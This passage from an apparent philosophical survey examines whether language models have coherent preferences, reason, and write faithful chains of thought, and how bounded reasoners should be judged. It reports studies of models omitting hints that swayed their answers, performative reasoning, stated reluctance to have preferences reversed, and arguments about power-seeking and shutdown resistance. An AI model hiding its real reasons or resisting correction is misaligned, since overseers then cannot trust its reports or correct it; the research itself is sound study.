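Andrews also describes a test of whether a model combines its credences and preferences when it chooses. A model could have coherent credences and consistent preferences but still make investments that don't depend on its credences. Nobody appears to have run this test on a language model.

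### From answers to actions

A model gives up nothing by choosing "A" over "B", and its choice has no effect. Economists distinguish such stated preferences from revealed preferences, which people show through choices whose results they have to live with. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing revealed preferences by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. Just over 60% of the time, the largest models named the painting to which they gave the highest utility.

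In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and strongly preferred ones designed to elicit the kind of thing they write when free to write anything. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. This qualifies an earlier argument by Goldstein, a member of the team, because it suggests that greater capability makes cycles rarer, even if it may not eliminate them.

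These models did what they had chosen, but doing so took no effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would make an effort to get what they prefer. They first measured seven models' preferences over which lives to save and which policies to adopt. The resulting utility functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which prize was at stake.

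The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Offering a preferred outcome also produced no better entries than offering no outcome. The models could do better, since entries written after a plea for extra effort won 76.8% of the time. They did worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of their comparisons with entries written for no stated cause.

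These models probably haven't broken the means-end norm, because it applies to those who *intend* an end, and a model may rank one outcome above another without intending to bring it about. The models may also not have believed that the sponsor's money was real. The harmful causes seem to count against that explanation, but training to avoid harm could make a model respond badly to such a cause even without that belief.

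The rankings are real regularities in the models' answers and predict further answers well, but they don't seem to be goals. The request itself did affect what the models did, which suggests that the user's instructions play much of the role that a desire plays in a person. A test of instrumental rationality for a model like this should probably begin with the task it has accepted.

### Must capable agents become utility maximisers?

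Today's models might fall short of instrumental rationality only because they are not yet capable enough. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems will come to act as expected utility maximisers. He reasoned that an agent whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory wastes resources on circular trades and bad gambles, and that an agent that can improve itself will try to fix this fault.

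Goldstein expects the repair to fail as long as AI systems are built on next-word prediction. He suggests that people could use money pumps to drain the resources of an AI that had turned against them. But he accepts that a model can choose consistently when it is given a record of its earlier choices, so the plan would work only on an AI that kept no record of its trades.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion is nearly uninformative even if it is true. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. The recruit from the dean's office who paid $60 to end up with the original contract also maximises expected utility, given a utility function that ranks three swaps above everything else. If every possible behaviour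 maximises some utility function, we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it will maximise one.

Omohundro's defenders can accept this and add an assumption about what the agent cares about. A recruit who cares only about the final contract and the money has wasted $60. Developers tend to make such assumptions true because customers pay for agents that get results, and Shah allows that people may build goal-directed AI for reasons like this. The prediction then depends more on customer demand than on the theorem.

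A utility function also has some content if it predicts behaviour. One can write down the twitching robot's function only after watching it twitch, but the functions that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to some choices predicted others. Those functions did not predict how hard the models would work, though, so a function that predicts one kind of behaviour may not predict another.

In a 2023 essay, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step, the claim that money pump arguments show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose out.

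Imagine an agent that books holidays. It prefers a week in Lisbon for $1,000 to the same week for $1,050, but it has no preference between a week in the Alps and Lisbon at either price. This means it isn't indifferent between the Alps and Lisbon at $1,000. If it were, adding $50 to the price of Lisbon would make it prefer the Alps.

The agent starts with the cheap week in Lisbon. A dealer offers to swap it for the Alps, and the agent accepts because it has no preference against the swap. The dealer then offers Lisbon at $1,050 in exchange for the Alps, and the agent accepts for the same reason. It ends up with the week it started with and $50 less.

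Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up Lisbon at $1,000, the agent refuses Lisbon at $1,050 and keeps the Alps. It has lost nothing by its own standards. The policy leaves the agent's preferences incomplete and doesn't make it act against any of them, since it had no preference between the Alps and the more expensive week in Lisbon.

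Defenders of completeness object that this makes the agent's choices depend on the past. Another agent that had held the Alps booking all along could accept the more expensive week, although both agents face the same options from then on. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Even if that is right about rationality, it does little to support Omohundro's prediction that such agents would lose resources, because an agent that remembers what it gave up doesn't lose any.

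Incomplete preferences can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent, though. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two choices an agent faces. On heads, it can give Ann three days' holiday or Bob one. On tails, it can give Ann one day or Bob three. If the agent has no preference between days for Ann and days for Bob, it might give Bob his one day on heads and Ann her one day on tails. Each would then get half a day on average, whereas the opposite choices would have given each a day and a half.

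Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent makes only one choice and so has no earlier choice to go back on. Planning before the toss would prevent it, and so would treating a day for Ann as worth the same as a day for Bob. But an agent that fixes many such exchange rates in advance will come to behave as though its preferences were complete. This gives Omohundro's side some support, but only for agents that often face choices they couldn't plan for.

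The dispute matters for safety. An AI that would rather stay on than be shut down has a motive to resist shutdown. Thornley has proposed training agents to lack any preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would not give anything up to change the timing. If capable agents had to have complete preferences, that proposal could not work for them.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument from exploitation as a whole. Its premises are that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and that avoiding exploitation requires acting as if one maximised expected utility. Its conclusion is that advanced AI will act in that way. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks that seeing how it fails helps us work out how to model advanced AI.

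An agent can be safe from exploitation without satisfying the axioms. If it repairs software and never trades, it can have circular preferences about desserts without losing money. If it does trade, it can have a spending limit and a rule against buying back what it has just sold. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort, and some aren't worth removing. The pressure that Omohundro describes is real where mistakes cause serious losses, so one would expect the most harmful inconsistencies to disappear first and minor ones to linger.

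### Do most goals favour seeking power?

Omohundro also argued that utility maximisers with very different goals will pursue many of the same things, such as their own survival, more resources and protection from changes to their goals, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used this idea, known as instrumental convergence, to argue that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe by default.

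In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks which choices instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If the agent's utilities for the four outcomes are random and independent, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four.

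He also finds a bias, which can be quite small, towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent must choose among one sure outcome and two coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. If all the utilities are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the sure outcome is the best choice about 37% of the time rather than 33%, because a coin toss's expected utility is the average of two utilities, and averages are less often extreme.

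The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that his results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

One objection to Gallow's result is that nobody will give an AI random desires. An agent with random utilities is as likely to want an empty warehouse as a full one, whereas people give AI agents goals that money and computing power help with, such as running a business or winning a contract. Even a small bias can also add up over the thousands of choices an agent may face. Gallow's result still means that anyone who predicts that an AI will seek power has to argue from the goals its training gives it, because rationality alone doesn't settle the question.

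The little evidence on those goals is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, while models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future, which fits Gallow's third bias. These were again stated choices, and the researchers point out that they don't show models resisting such changes.

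### Coherent preferences can still be bad

Mazeika and colleagues also used their method to work out how a model trades one good against another. They asked about different numbers of lives in various countries. For each country, they fitted a curve that flattens as the number of lives rises, then compared the curves. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

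None of this violates an axiom. An agent that always counts one Japanese life as ten American ones can have complete and transitive preferences, and no one could exploit it with a money pump. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Making such a model's preferences more consistent would only make it act on them more reliably.

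## Is a language model reasoning when it works through a problem?

Someone can arrive at coherent beliefs by luck or by copying them from someone else. Whether they reasoned depends on how they got from one belief to the next. Reasoning models write out steps that look like an argument, and the argument is often good. But a photocopier can also produce a good argument, so we can't tell from the text alone whether the model reasoned.

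### What makes a step an inference

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet. *Inferential Transitions*, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, describes someone who has been through a bizarre psychology experiment and now, whenever they think about who is president, also thinks that the sun will one day explode. One thought causes another in both cases, but only the first person makes an inference.

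A step from one thought to another isn't reasoning just because their subjects are related, as rain and wet streets are and the president and the sun are not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. This person may come to pass from "I will eat a banana tomorrow" to "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" out of habit alone. The first thought supports the second, but that support plays no part in why the person moves from one to the other.

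Now suppose a language model writes "The road is wet, so it rained." It may have inferred that it rained, or it may be like the banana eater. Which is true depends on what an inference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's answer is that to infer is to take one's premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. This is known as the taking condition. It would explain why inferring seems to be something people do, and can do badly, rather than something that happens to them. It would also explain why it is odd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence for this.

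The model's word "so" may not be a sign of taking, since a text predictor might write it only because writers usually do. Asking the model afterwards whether a wet road is evidence of rain doesn't help much either. It will probably answer yes, but the taking condition requires this judgement to be part of why the model wrote "it rained", and a later answer can't show that it was. Mentioning that a street-cleaning truck has just gone past would be more informative. If the model then stops concluding that it rained, it is at least sensitive to whether the wet road is good evidence. This may still not meet the condition, which requires the model to represent the wet road as support. McHugh and Way (2016) point out in *Against the Taking Condition* that one can treat a premise as support without representing it as support.

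The condition has a serious problem even for people. Suppose that taking is a belief. A walker who believes that the road is wet, and that this supports the claim that it rained, still has to get from those two beliefs to the conclusion. That step looks like another inference, so it needs another taking belief, and so on without end. The taking belief also has to be justified. If only an earlier inference can justify it, the walker must have completed infinitely many inferences before starting.

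Boghossian later suggested that taking is an intuition, a way things strike the thinker, which needs no justification. To address the remaining problem, he gave the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and who does so without stopping to reason. Smithies replies in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the player hits a backhand because of a belief that the ball is coming to the left, and that combining this belief with the general intention is itself an inference, though a very fast one.

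The condition also seems too demanding. Smithies gives the example of a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" The toddler has worked out who is home, but presumably has no concept of evidence or support. Toddlers act for reasons even though nobody holds them responsible for their actions, so Boghossian can't deny that this is inference just because nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning. As for the horoscope, McHugh and Way argue that drawing a conclusion you judge to be unsupported could be a basic way of being irrational. Explaining what is wrong with it doesn't require a taking state in every ordinary inference.

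The case for dropping the condition seems strong. If we drop it, a model, like the toddler, could infer that it rained without representing the wet road as evidence. But we would then need another way to distinguish the model from the banana eater.

### Rules and resemblances

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a step in thought is an inference when it follows a logical rule built into the mind. In their view, thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do, and the rule applies because of that structure, whatever the thoughts are about. An inference need not be slow or conscious. In one experiment they describe, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made q come to mind more readily. When q appeared instead, p did not come to mind more readily, which suggests that the participants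 were following a rule rather than just associating two ideas.

On this account, a built-in routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is not an inference, because the routine applies only to rain and streets. A model that has merely learned that "it rained" often follows "the road is wet" isn't inferring either. It would be inferring if it applied a rule such as "if A then B; A; therefore B" whatever A and B were. One could test this with nonsense words, for instance by telling the model that if the road is glibbed then it florped, and that the road is glibbed. The test would not be conclusive, because a system can conform to a rule that isn't built into it or break one that is.

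That makes evidence from inside the network important. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) cites work suggesting that the type of network behind language models doesn't use variables, which are placeholders like A and B that can stand for any content. Much of that work is from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The rule needn't be a good one. If the model relies on "if it rained, the road is wet" and concludes from the wet road that it rained, it commits a fallacy, since a burst pipe would also wet the road. A mind with this fallacy built in as a rule would still be making inferences, though bad ones.

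The philosopher Cameron Buckner has a less demanding standard for inference, which he thinks is a refined kind of association, with no sharp line between the two. Gottlieb and colleagues describe his example of lions that have learned to hunt giraffes, which lions normally avoid because giraffes can kick. When a giraffe gets stuck in a sandy riverbed, a lioness recognises the scene as similar to ones in which giraffes were safe to attack. Buckner counts this as an inference, although it involves no formal rule, because the lioness flexibly interprets the same animal as dangerous in one setting and as prey in another.

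Our model plausibly meets this standard if it groups the wet road with the many descriptions it has processed in which rain came first, but groups it differently when the text mentions a burst pipe. So the same sentence is probably an inference for Buckner. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it is an inference only if the right kind of rule produced it, and for Boghossian, only if the model took the wet road to be evidence.

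### Must a thinker be mostly rational?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT infers nothing because it doesn't think at all:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Gottlieb and colleagues describe a modest standard of rationality. Under it, a thinker counts as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. People meet this standard despite their familiar errors of judgement.

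The second premise comes from Stoljar and Zhang's claim that ChatGPT's beliefs, if it had any, would start from statistical patterns in English. It might believe that the words "it rained" often follow "the road is wet", but this fact about writing is a poor reason to think that it rained. If the conclusion is also about words, the inference could be correct, but then ChatGPT would be thinking only about words.

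They support the first premise by asking us to imagine something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational one. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that to infer is to think. A maths teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's working concludes that the pupil made a bad inference, but an inference all the same. They argue that all three accounts allow for incorrect inferences, since someone can wrongly take a premise to support a conclusion, a mind can have a bad rule built into it, and the lioness can misjudge the depth of the sand and get kicked.

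This is right about single mistakes, and it shows that anything irrational must be a thinker, but it doesn't refute the first premise. Stoljar and Zhang can accept that and still deny that anything could be irrational nearly all the time. The teacher recognises the mistake as an inference partly because the rest of the pupil's work makes sense. If every line were like the mistaken one, the teacher might wonder whether the pupil was doing algebra or only writing down symbols.

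Their second premise looks weaker. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone, so training on text doesn't have to confine a system to facts about text. And if models do make inferences, it is hard to believe that most are bad, since models write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line.

### Do models only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues believe that if language models think at all, they probably only associate and don't infer, which would make their minds arational rather than irrational.

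They distinguish associations from inferences by what can change a step in someone's thinking. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. They later learn that the fish had been poisoned, but the smell still makes them feel sick. An association weakens when someone repeatedly meets one thing without the other (extinction) or when one of them is paired with something good or bad (counterconditioning). Inferences, by contrast, respond to reasons. If you found out that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

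They then go through the ways of changing a language model:

- **More pre-training.** A model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" from one peculiar sentence. After training on an encyclopedia, where that pair is rare, it no longer does so. They classify this as extinction.
- **Human feedback.** Raters give low scores to "That's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it. They classify this as counterconditioning.
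- **Changing the settings.** Developers can make the choice of words more random, but this is like attaching electrodes to a brain and reveals nothing about the kind of step involved.
- **Chatting.** A user can tell the model that it is wrong. But a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, and Gottlieb and colleagues think a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights. The model therefore can't come to believe what the user says, and nobody can act on a reason they don't believe.

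They don't discuss the training that reasoning models get on problems with checkable answers. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, note that this training can reward correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers. The training also looks like counterconditioning, since a bad score discourages whatever led to it.

But how someone learned to take a step doesn't determine what kind of step it is. A child who is rewarded for correct long divisions and scolded for wrong ones can learn a method that works on new numbers. Rewarding a model across thousands of different problems likewise favours whatever the successful solutions have in common, which could be a general method rather than a link between two particular thoughts.

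The test also requires that conditioning be the only direct way to change the step. But a reasoning model can write "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and continue with the right number without being rewarded or punished in between. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the model acquired no belief because its weights stayed the same. Yet a person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their mind during a conversation they will soon forget. It seems natural to say that they believed the conclusion for those few minutes, and the text of a conversation could similarly hold a model's temporary beliefs.

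Gottlieb and colleagues concede that chatting doesn't seem to be extinction or counterconditioning. If chatting changes a model's steps at all, then something other than conditioning can change them, and the test no longer classifies them as associations. This doesn't prove that they are inferences, because a step can be neither, like the built-in routine about rain and wet streets.

### Is imitating reasoning enough?

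In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) starts from definitions of reasoning rather than a theory of inference. He finds that most of them describe thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that language models don't do this. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a fixed function that maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token, and argues that nothing in training guarantees that these probabilities conform to logic.

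Højer proposes measuring how close a model comes to reasoning. If someone rewords a problem without changing its logic, the model's predictions should hardly change. If a text contains the premises of a valid argument, the model should give the conclusion a probability close to 1. But he thinks good results would show only how stable the model's predictions are. He prefers to call what models do "inference" in the statistical sense of predicting from data, which is much weaker than the philosophical sense.

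Kempt and Lavie reach the opposite conclusion, though they don't discuss Højer's paper. They accept that early language models were "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine words without understanding them. But they argue that reasoning models are different because they build on their own text, try out approaches and correct mistakes. In their view, imitating how someone thinks a problem through can solve problems and produce new information, so it can be a kind of reasoning even without understanding. Children, too, learn to reason partly by imitation, and adults often use shortcuts they couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie also think this kind of reasoning is brittle, because the models lack common sense and contact with the world.

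Højer's description is too broad to show that models don't reason. A proof-checking program also moves from each state to the next by a fixed function, yet it follows logic. People aren't guaranteed to be consistent either. His measurements are more useful than his conclusion because they would detect failures like the one on the riddle about feathers and steel.

Kempt and Lavie's standard may be too easy to meet, since a pocket calculator also produces new information. They acknowledge that, on some tasks, models did as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written steps, but failed when given neither. In those cases, the extra text helped by giving the network room for more computation, not by imitating reasoning. Their argument is therefore strongest where the content of the written steps helps to produce the answer, which researchers can test.

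### Does the chain of thought produce the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful, roughly, if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as a path from the question through the chain to the answer. If changing the chain doesn't change the answer, the model may have answered directly from the question.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by planting errors in a model's reasoning. They took problems the model had solved correctly in several steps, changed one step (for example, by turning a 2 into a 7 or asserting a wrong answer with great confidence), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The problems included school maths, exam questions from many subjects and harder reasoning tasks. The table shows how often the model followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

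| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama depended on the written steps much more when the problem was hard for them. The kinds of error could explain part of the difference, since the original school maths tests altered only numbers and operations. Jia and Mu therefore altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems too, and Gemma followed those errors 64.5% of the time. The figure for harder reasoning is probably too high, though, because people who checked a random sample by hand found a rate of 24%, where the automatic labels gave 44%. Even 24% is more than the 15% for exam questions and zero for school maths.

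The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained to reason, followed far fewer errors than the other two. Jia and Mu suggest that it has learned to check itself, but their labels overcounted explicit corrections, and they kept only its longer chains of thought. All three models are also small.

A low score in this test may mean that the model didn't need the chain, or that it read the bad step, compared it with the question and rejected it. In the second case the model may be reasoning well, like a person who ignores a wrong number in their notes.

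In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by leaving the chain unaltered and examining the internal activity of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from that activity at each point in the chain, and had another model read the chain so far and report whether it had reached an answer. On exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the model reading the chain could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reading model improved at more similar rates.

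The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did, so a score of 0 means both rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its work on the harder science questions may also have been for show. Stopping the chain once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on exam questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy.

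Phrases such as "wait" and sudden changes of approach appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably. This suggests that they usually accompany real uncertainty rather than being performative.

### What the chain leaves out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, is the best-known study of whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark suggesting which answer the user favours, then looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the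 time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. These rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

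A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A more mundane possible explanation is that short answers omit the hint along with most of the working.

When a model uses a hint without mentioning it in its chain of thought, the chain may still have helped produce the answer. The hint might affect which steps the model writes, and those steps might then lead it to the answer. The chain would then be one of the causes of the answer, though an incomplete record of them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommended thinking of the chain as a scratchpad for hard tasks rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. If so, the chain should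 be most reliable on tasks where the model needs it, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this.

### Rationalisation in models and people

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful chains of thought without planting hints or errors. When researchers asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", models sometimes produced arguments for "yes" both times. Each argument looked reasonable on its own, but something other than the facts about X and Y, such as a bias towards "yes", must have influenced the answers. The paper calls this implicit post-hoc rationalisation.

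People do something similar. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe Marcus, who goes through a brutal initiation to join a fraternity and then likes it more than someone who joined a similar one without hazing. If asked why, he might well praise the parties. Psychologists say instead that he believes he isn't stupid and that only a stupid person would suffer so much to join a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people who already think they are stupid, as one would expect if they lacked the premise that they aren't.

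Marcus's reasons are a rationalisation, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think he did infer that the fraternity is excellent, from premises he wouldn't mention. The same could be true of a model that gets a hint. "The user seems to know the subject and thinks the answer is C, so it is probably C" is a reasonable inference. If the model reaches C this way and then writes a paragraph of chemistry to justify it, the model has reasoned, but its chain of thought misrepresents that reasoning.

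Accounts of inference therefore differ on what an unfaithful chain shows. By the taking condition, a model that settled on C because of the hint did not infer C from the chemistry, whatever it wrote, though it may have inferred C from the hint. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, whether the model inferred its answer depends on whether a logical rule produced it inside the network, and the chain is at best indirect evidence of that. An unfaithful chain is unsurprising on Buckner's account, because a model can recognise a question as similar to others it has met, answer on that basis and add an argument. The lioness makes the same kind of judgement without offering an argument.

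Marcus has already made up his mind by the time he praises the parties, though he may talk himself into liking the fraternity even more. The model, by contrast, writes its justification before its final answer, so the justification can still affect the answer. Even if the model initially favors C and starts by arguing for it, a calculation along the way can come out against C, and the model can change its answer.

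## How should reasoners with limited time and computation be judged?

The tests described so far mostly compare AI systems with an ideal reasoner, whose credences are coherent, whose choices never form a cycle and who updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. No person or machine can match that reasoner on problems of realistic size, because the calculations take too long. If nobody is obliged to do what they can't, falling short of the ideal is not always a fault, and we need another way to tell when it is.

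### Too many possibilities

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient might have any combination of 30 conditions. There are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. To follow Bayes' rule exactly, the doctor has to calculate a new credence for each combination whenever a test result arrives. Each extra condition doubles the number of combinations. With 300 conditions there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The small protein example, which a reasoning model solved correctly, had only four hypotheses.

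Sometimes the doctor can assess each condition separately because evidence about one reveals nothing about the rest, but evidence often connects them. If flu and pneumonia can both cause a cough, learning that a coughing patient has pneumonia makes flu less likely. Clever methods exploit a problem's structure, but the cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that exact solutions to the problems people face are often intractable, meaning that nobody could compute them in a reasonable time.

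### Good enough, or the best program

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who can calculate which of his options is best. Simon's alternative was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. In an example from Lieder and Griffiths, someone who wants to win at least $5 chooses among seven gambles. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person takes it without looking at the other five.

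Someone considering offers one at a time should stop when waiting for another is no longer worth the time and trouble. Suppose someone is selling a bicycle, offers are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, and waiting for each new offer costs $2 in time and trouble. The seller should accept anything above $80. If the seller already has an offer of $80, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being higher, by $10 on average, so waiting for it is worth exactly the $2 it costs. If waiting cost $8 an offer, the seller should accept anything above $60.

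The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), say that Simon's approach describes how real people and firms decide but never became a general theory of how to design agents. They also reject three other standards. A perfectly rational agent always does what maximises expected utility, but working that out takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial settings. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best act when it started thinking, so a chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A third kind of agent chooses the best series of calculations for each decision, but choosing them is itself a calculation, often harder than the original problem.

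Bounded optimality is a standard for programs instead of acts. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. Some program must meet this standard, whereas there may be none that meets other standards of rationality. A bounded-optimal chess program can still make a bad move, because a program that avoided that mistake might play worse overall. The best program can also change with the machine, since a faster chip makes it worthwhile to look further ahead.

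### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to the human mind and call it resource rationality. In simplified form, their formula for the best way to make a single decision is

h* = the method h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

Here h is any method that a particular brain can carry out, u is the utility of the resulting decision or belief, and E is the expected value. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention.

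Suppose someone choosing a phone contract can either read all the small print, which takes three hours and saves $60 on average, or compare the headline prices, which takes a quarter of an hour and saves $50. For someone who values an hour at $10, the careful method is worth 60 − 30 = $30 and the quick one 50 − 2.50 = $47.50. For someone who values an hour at $2, the figures are $54 and $49.50, so that person should read the small print.

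People don't have to do this sum themselves. Doing so would bring back the problem of calculating how much to calculate. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, experience or other people usually supply a method that works well across the situations a person meets. Someone using such a method will sometimes decide too hastily or think for too long, so one bad decision doesn't show that the method was irrational.

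### When simple rules win

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can beat a complex one even when people have unlimited time and computation. According to their theory of ecological rationality, a rule is rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which people use it.

This can happen when data are scarce. Suppose a baker wants to know the average demand for bread on each day of the week. Each day's true average typically differs from the overall average by about 2 loaves, while chance makes sales on any one day vary by about 6. The baker could average past sales separately for each day of the week, or use one average for all seven days.

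| Weeks of records | Typical error, separate averages | Typical error, one average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 loaves | 2.6 loaves |
| 20 | 1.3 loaves | 2.1 loaves |

After two weeks, each weekday's separate average uses only two days of data and mostly reflects chance. The single average ignores real differences between weekdays but uses all fourteen days. The more complex rule, with separate averages, starts to do better than the single average in the eighth week.

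A Bayesian who knew how much weekdays tend to differ could beat both rules by moving each weekday's average part of the way towards the overall average. So the example doesn't refute the ideal standard, but it shows that more calculation can make a forecast worse when the forecaster lacks the background knowledge that the standard assumes.

### When should a model stop thinking?

This trade-off applies to every question a reasoning model answers. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model determines whether and how long to think about a request. Developers can also lower the model's effort, which Anthropic describes as giving up some capability for speed and lower cost.

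*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when a model should stop thinking. The model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each token it writes. It should stop when it can expect more thinking to raise its chance of being right by no more than the penalty for the extra tokens.

With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, one of the values the researchers used, 2,000 more tokens are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy by more than two percentage points. If a model is 60% likely to be right and those tokens would raise that to 90%, it should continue. If they would raise it only to 61%, it should stop. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence can't distinguish the two cases, because the model's current confidence is 60% in both. The researchers trained a small add-on to make the decision, and it shortened reasoning by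 20–60% with little loss of accuracy.

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained a small model to stop once its answer had stabilised. On a set of maths problems, it used 40% fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Savings this large are possible because, according to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), about half of all reasoning tokens come after the model's predicted answer last changes.

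Those later tokens may still have been worth generating. Adding up a bill a second time makes sense if the first total could easily be wrong, even if the second total turns out to be the same. Stopping early is rational when further thought isn't expected to help enough to justify the extra time and computation, and a model has to judge that before it knows whether its answer will change.

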